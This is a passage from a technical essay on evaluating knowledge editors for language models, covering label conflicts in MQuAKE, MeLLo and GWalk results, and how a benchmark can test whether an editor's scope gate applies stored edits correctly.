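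With Llama-3.1-8B and all 3,000 cases edited, resolving the conflicts between edited cases raised GWalk's accuracy from 39.6% to 71.4%. With 100 edited cases, the same correction raised it from 38% to 70%, although the audit found just 14 conflicts at that size. Fixing 14 labels can account for at most 14 of those 32 points, so something else must also have differed between the runs.

The audit also shows why it is useful to score unedited cases separately. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the corrected MQuAKE-T, with Mistral-7B and 500 edited cases.

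| Editor | Edited cases | Unedited cases |
|---|---|---|
| MeLLo | 48.4 | 7.9 |
| GWalk | 51.2 | 45.2 |

The two editors look almost equally good on edited cases alone. Wrong matches probably cause part of the gap on unedited cases, but the gate can't explain the whole gap because the editors also split questions differently. In one example from the audit, the model correctly outputs India as the film *Premam*'s country of origin. MeLLo then retrieves an edit that places the creation of Carnatic music in Poland, and generates a question about Poland's capital.

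To correct the labels, Zhong, Lu and colleagues hide any stored edit that would change an unedited step of the current question. Suppose one case asks where the founder of Larch Labs lives, and Edit 1, which belongs to another case, changes the answer from "Oslo" to "Lisbon". Hiding Edit 1 makes the old label, "Oslo", correct again. Changing the label to "Lisbon" would also have corrected it and kept a useful test of whether the gate can connect the question with Edit 1. Hiding edits makes the labels reliable but removes interactions between cases.

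### A test that would separate the definitions

A test can distinguish between the definitions of scope only if it includes queries that are in scope under one definition and out of scope under another. The table below shows each query's word overlap with the prompt of Edit 1, the RippleEdits criterion that covers the query, and whether the gate should use Edit 1 to answer it. Edit 1 is always in the store. As before, Edit 2 makes Tom the founder of Larch Labs, and Edit 3 makes Ada the founder of Fir Labs.

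| Other edit in the store | Query | Word overlap | RippleEdits criterion | Use Edit 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | "In which city does Ada Penn live?" | 0.75 | None | No |
| None | "In which city was Ada Venn born?" | 0.56 | Relation specificity | No |
| None | "In which city does Mira Holt live?" | 0.56 | Subject aliasing | Yes |
| None | "In which country does the founder of Larch Labs live?" | 0.31 | None (three facts) | Yes |
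| None | "Where is the person who started Larch Labs based?" | 0 | Composition through the subject | Yes |
| Edit 2 | "Where is the person who started Larch Labs based?" | 0 | Composition through the subject | No |
| Edit 3 | "In which city does the founder of Fir Labs live?" | 0.42 | None | Yes |

The look-alikes should include other subjects and other relations, since a gate can handle one kind and fail on the other. Benchmarks could test the second kind as Li and colleagues did, by comparing each query against 16 keys with the right subject but the wrong relation. Their trained addresses ranked the right key first for 86% of queries, compared with 31% for the model's raw activations.

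In that isolated test, the addresses also accepted 99% of the queries they should have accepted. But in the finished editor, the gates rarely opened for rewordings. A test should therefore use the gate in its final form, inside the complete editor.

A benchmark also needs queries that share no words with the edit, because a strict distance gate can score perfectly on look-alikes by rejecting almost everything. The labels for these queries must take all the stored edits into account together. A program can derive each answer from the background facts before and after applying the edits, and repeat this whenever the store changes. It must also record which edits each new answer depends on, since an answer can require two edits.

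A test's background assumptions have to be explicit, including which facts stay the same when someone moves. Some rules usually hold but have exceptions, such as the rule in Moteu Ngoli and colleagues' benchmark that spouses share a nationality. These should count as certain only if the test explicitly defines them that way.

Pairs of backgrounds can show whether a gate uses these facts. In one background, Mira Holt is Ada's pen name, and in the other, it is Tom's pen name. The query and the stored edit are the same in both, but Edit 1 applies only in the first. A gate that ignores the background makes the same decision both times, so it gets one of the two right. It scores 50% if each decision counts separately, and 0% if a pair counts only when both decisions are right.

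Invented names prevent the model's training from contradicting the background facts, but the model doesn't know those facts, so the editor has to get them from another source, such as a table. A second version with real people could test editors that rely on the model's own knowledge. Testers would have to check which background facts each model knows, or they could mistake missing knowledge for a bad gate.

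The test should record which edits the editor used as well as its final answer. An editor that splits queries may run its gate several times for one question, and a match in any of those runs counts as using the edit. An editor that derives consequences may match an entry derived from Edit 1 instead of Edit 1 itself, which also counts. Unnecessary but harmless use, such as applying a move from Oslo to Bergen to the question about Ada's country, needs its own category.

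Wrong acceptances and wrong rejections also need separate scores, because how much each matters depends on what people ask. Suppose an edit applies to 100 of 10,000 queries, and a gate is right 95% of the time both on those queries and on the rest. It accepts 95 queries correctly and 495 wrongly, so about 84% of the queries it accepts should have gone to the unedited model. On a test with equal numbers of in-scope and out-of-scope queries, that share would be only 5%.

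Before using such a test to compare gates, researchers can check it by running a gate that always fires, one that never fires, and Singh's oracle, which can choose any set of stored edits, including none. If either fixed gate matches the oracle on a group of queries, that group alone can't show whether a gate makes good decisions. A group of look-alikes will fail this check because a gate that never fires is perfect there. A test therefore has to combine look-alikes with entailed queries and require a gate to do well on both.
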